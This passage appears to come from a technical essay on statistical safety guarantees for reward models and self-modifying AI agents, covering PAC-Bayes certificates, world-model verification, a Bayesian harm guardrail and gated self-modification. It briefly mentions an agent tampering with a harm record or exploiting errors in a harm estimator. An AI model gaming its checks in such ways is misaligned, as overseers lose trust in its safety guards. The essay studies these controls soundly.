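| It also predicts labels well on the trained policy's outputs | Comparisons that include those outputs, and a limit on later changes to the policy |
| The labels express what people want | Labellers whose mistakes are not systematic |
| The resulting behaviour avoids harm | High scores only for acceptable outputs, even in rare cases |

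PAC-Bayes bounds establish only the claim in the first row, though they do so even when every posterior in the chain is approximate. The other three claims need evidence from elsewhere.

### When the model changes its own data

Updating a reward model changes the outputs on which people later judge it, an effect known as performative shift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. This record is less informative if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

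Inequality (5) conditions on the past, so it accounts for the influence of earlier models but not for the distribution that the new model will produce. The developer has to limit the shift to extend the certificate to that distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of comparisons, which is at most √(KL/2). Suppose that prompts and labelling stay the same, but both outputs in each comparison now come from the new policy. If the new policy is within 0.01 nats of the old one, the divergence for a pair of outputs is at most 0.02 nats, and the error rate can rise by at most 0.1. If the policies are 2 nats apart, the limit exceeds 1, so the old certificate guarantees nothing about the new outputs.

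Sengupta also gives the exact condition in Perdomo and colleagues' convergence result. Repeated retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, where ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient changes.

For example, suppose a model learns people's preferred answer length under squared loss, for which γ/β is 1. People get used to what they see, so their preferred length is 100 words plus half the current model's answer length. If the model starts at 100 words, its answer length moves to 150, 175 and 187.5, and approaches 200. If people instead added 1.2 times the model's length, its answers would grow to 220 words, then 364, and never settle.

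At 200 words, the model predicts people's preferences correctly and would have a good certificate, but people would have preferred 100 words without the model's influence. Convergence means that the model fits the data it helps to produce, and those data may not reflect what people originally wanted. The condition is also hard to check. Sengupta treats ε as a setting that the developer must choose, and notes that no method for estimating it during operation comes with its own guarantee.

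### From labels to harm

The labels might be a poor guide to what people want, even if a test shows that the reward model predicts them well on the final policy's outputs. More comparisons wouldn't reveal this, because the certificate treats every label as correct. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most data sources can't identify a unique reward function even with unlimited data, and that many reward-learning methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about how people produce the data.

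In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to the scores of all outputs for a prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, so comparisons show which of two outputs is better but not whether either is acceptable. If all 16 candidates for a prompt contain dangerous instructions, the top-ranked one will be dangerous even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Serious harms may also be too rare to affect an average. Even if the loss measured harm directly, a certificate of 0.01 would allow 10,000 harmful outputs in a million. A developer who observes no harm in v independent tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is at most about 3/v. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million tests, and someone must judge each result reliably.

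Developers' safety frameworks cover risks of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. It applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. A reward-model certificate could be evidence about such risks only if all the premises in the table hold.

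### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove more than good average performance. Their proposed family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

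They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof that people can read and check. Strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A PAC-Bayes certificate is similar, except that the bound itself may fail with probability δ.

A certificate for a reward model would still not qualify, because the definition requires a world model that covers all future effects relevant to safety. The certificate has none, and its assumptions about the world are implicit in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues think a rigorous account of how neural networks generalise could support conclusions about a wider range of inputs than developers have tested. But they expect the distribution of inputs to change over time, especially when powerful AI systems create new situations, so they consider a world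 model necessary for strong guarantees.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the developer's problem to convincing others that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather work directly on identifying the threats people are concerned about.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, answers such objections. It accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that a model can be incomplete without being wrong. For instance, engineers may not be able to predict a system's exact temperature but still know that it will stay below 50 degrees. A guarantee that holds for every temperature below 50 is then valid in reality. A monitor can also compare observations with the model's predictions during operation and switch to a more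 cautious system if they disagree.

Critics also doubt that anyone can prove a failure rate of zero, or prove anything useful over long periods. The reply is that a guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that a system can operate for a limited period and then shut down unless the developer verifies it again. The developer can also pair an advanced controller with a simple backup, and then needs to verify only that the backup could recover from whatever the advanced controller does in the next few steps.

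These replies are strongest for systems with measurable limits and a safe fallback, such as a vehicle that can stop. They are less convincing for a reward model, because it is hard to state a conservative range for what people want, and a backup can't undo the effect of bad advice someone has already followed.

Errors in a world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000.

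### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They start with a list of theories about the world, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from any proposed action. Bayes' rule updates the theories' weights as data arrive. The true theory is unknown, so the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

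Let p be the prior weight of the true theory, and choose a number α below δp. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept,  (17)

at every time and for every proposed action. The data need not be i.i.d., and the agent's own actions may influence them. The theorem assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable, that it includes the true theory with positive prior weight, and that the posterior is exact.

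Suppose that three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.80 |

The average probability of harm under the posterior is only 0.012. The guardrail drops theory 3 at α = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.02, but keeps all three theories at α = 0.0005, which raises the bound to 0.80. For δ = 0.05, the larger α is valid only if the true theory had a prior weight above 0.2, while the smaller α requires only a weight above 0.01. Since nobody knows which theory is true, a cautious developer has to choose a small α and may reject many harmless actions.

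Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for i.i.d. data that doesn't require α. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. This version holds once enough data have arrived, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

The proof of (17) uses the exact posterior to show that the true theory keeps enough weight. At each step, Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability the true theory assigned to the new observation, divided by the average probability under all the theories. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of this factor has a mean of at most 1, so the inverse of the true theory's weight is a supermartingale. It starts at 1/p, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's weight stays above δp, which is more than α, and the guardrail never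 drops the true theory. The guardrail also needs the exact weights to decide which theories to keep.

An approximate update can break this argument. In the earlier example, an approximation removed all of predictor B's weight with a step error of only 0.00005 nats. If B had been the true theory, the guardrail would have dropped it permanently. A limit on the errors in the log density would repair the proof. If every e_t in equation (14) lies between −η and η, the true theory's approximate weight after T updates is at least exp(−2Tη) times its exact weight, so the developer can compensate by multiplying α by exp(−2Tη). After 50 updates, α must be 2.7 times smaller for η = 0.01 and about 22,000 times smaller for η = 0.1. However, Gaussian approximations rarely satisfy such a limit, and developers usually can't check it.

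The bound also doesn't apply directly to a Gaussian over a network's weights, because a Gaussian assigns probability zero to each individual setting of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid these requirements by giving a weaker guarantee.

| | PAC-Bayes certificate | Bayesian harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average loss on data like the sample | Probability of harm from one proposed action |
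| Needs the true theory on the list | No | Yes |
| Needs an exact posterior | No | Yes |
| Covers new kinds of action | No | Yes, if the assumptions hold |

If the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin with two candidate theories, one that it favours heads and the other that it favours tails by the same amount. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

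The experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten actions, where one of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the average rewards. A reward above a threshold counted as harm and ended the episode. With a uniform prior over the patterns, δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so harm and reward were both low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and harm was frequent. Intermediate values performed similarly to a simpler guardrail that used the average probability of harm. The agent could update its beliefs over all 1,024 patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how the bound behaves with an approximate posterior.

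Unlike a reward-model certificate, which is based on labels, the Bayesian approach can represent the difference between a label and what it is supposed to measure. Suppose that under one theory the harm signal marks actual harm, and under another it marks only recorded harm. The theories make the same predictions while the recording works, so data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can reject an action that would tamper with the record.

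Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems. They are particularly concerned that an agent could learn to exploit mistakes in a neural network's estimate of harm. Optimising against a reward model is dangerous for the same reason, so replacing the reward model with an approximate harm estimator would not remove the problem.

### A self-modifying agent with certificates

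Sengupta's system, SEA, applies bounds of this kind to an agent that changes itself. SEA keeps a language model frozen and adjusts a small policy for choosing among written instructions, such as "explore broadly" or "localise and edit early". It also changes the software around the model. SEA uses statistical tests called gates to decide whether to accept some of these changes.

The forgetting gate tests each proposed policy on n stored tasks and measures how far its average reward has fallen below the best earlier results. The policy is a list of numbers θ, and the gate treats it as the centre of a Gaussian Q_θ. At round t, the gate computes

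measured forgetting + √[ (KL(Q_θ||Q_0) + log(2√t/δ)) / (2n) ],  (18)

where the prior Q_0 stays frozen from the start. If the result is above a threshold, the gate shrinks the update and tries again, up to five times. With 50 stored tasks, a divergence of 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 50, the penalty is 0.26, so the threshold must be at least this high even if the agent has forgotten nothing. The gate also measures the reward of θ itself, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound covers policies drawn from the Gaussian around it.

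Another gate limits drift in a learned reward model, which gives each instruction a score. The gate converts score differences into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and compares them with those of a fixed reference model. It then uses a running statistic that stays valid under repeated checks to test whether the average difference in probability exceeds a limit. If the test detects too much drift, the system keeps the previous reward model.

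This gate protects human preferences only if the reference model represents them. Sengupta's experiments had no held-out human preferences, so the reference gave every instruction a score of zero. The gate therefore limited how far the reward model could move from treating all instructions as equally good. If one instruction wins 90% of its comparisons with another, a model that learns this differs from the reference by 0.4 on that pair, so the gate may block a correct update.

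Sengupta evaluated SEA on 52 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The table gives results for GPT-5.5, with one run per configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 |
| Control with SEA's scaffolding but no algorithms | 29 |
| Forgetting gate and its policy updates | 30 |
| Drift-gated reward model and its policy updates | 34 |
| Gate for software changes | 36 |
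| Full suite, without the software gate | 34 |

The full suite solved five more tasks than the control. With another language model, GLM 5.2, it solved 28 tasks and the control solved 24. The gate for software changes accepted no changes, so the run that tested it had the same configuration as the control, yet it solved seven more tasks. Variation between identical runs can therefore be larger than the gain from the full suite. The experiments counted solved tasks and did not measure how often the certificates were correct.

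Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved the system safe. He takes each statistical tool from published work and says it is an open conjecture whether the guarantees still hold when the agent produces its own data. He also notes that PAC-Bayes penalties become vacuous for high-dimensional posteriors, so results for a small policy over instructions may not apply to repeated updates of a network's weights.

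### Does the prior have to stay frozen?

According to Sengupta, the time-uniform bounds of Chugg and colleagues and the forgetting bounds of Friedman and Meir require a prior that doesn't depend on data, so they fail when an agent reuses its evolving policy as the prior. This is true if the bound uses a single growing sample and some of that sample has already shaped the prior, but not all PAC-Bayes bounds need such a prior. Haddouche and Guedj's theorem allows each prior to depend on earlier data, and the supermartingale in its proof also gives a bound that holds at all times.

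Bounding forgetting doesn't require a data-independent prior either. Inequality (8) uses the old posterior as its reference distribution and holds regardless of how the learner obtained that posterior. The main obstacle to bounding forgetting is the missing data from the old task.

In SEA, results on the stored tasks helped to select the latest policy, so it can be the prior only for a test on new tasks that were not used in training or selection. Suppose the policy goes through 50 updates of 0.1 nats each, all in the same direction. Its divergence from the frozen prior is then 250 nats, and with 50 stored tasks the penalty in (18) is 1.6, so the bound is vacuous. With the previous policy as the prior and 50 new tasks, the divergence is 0.1 nats and the penalty is 0.24. An ordinary held-out test of one policy on those new tasks would have a penalty of 0.17.
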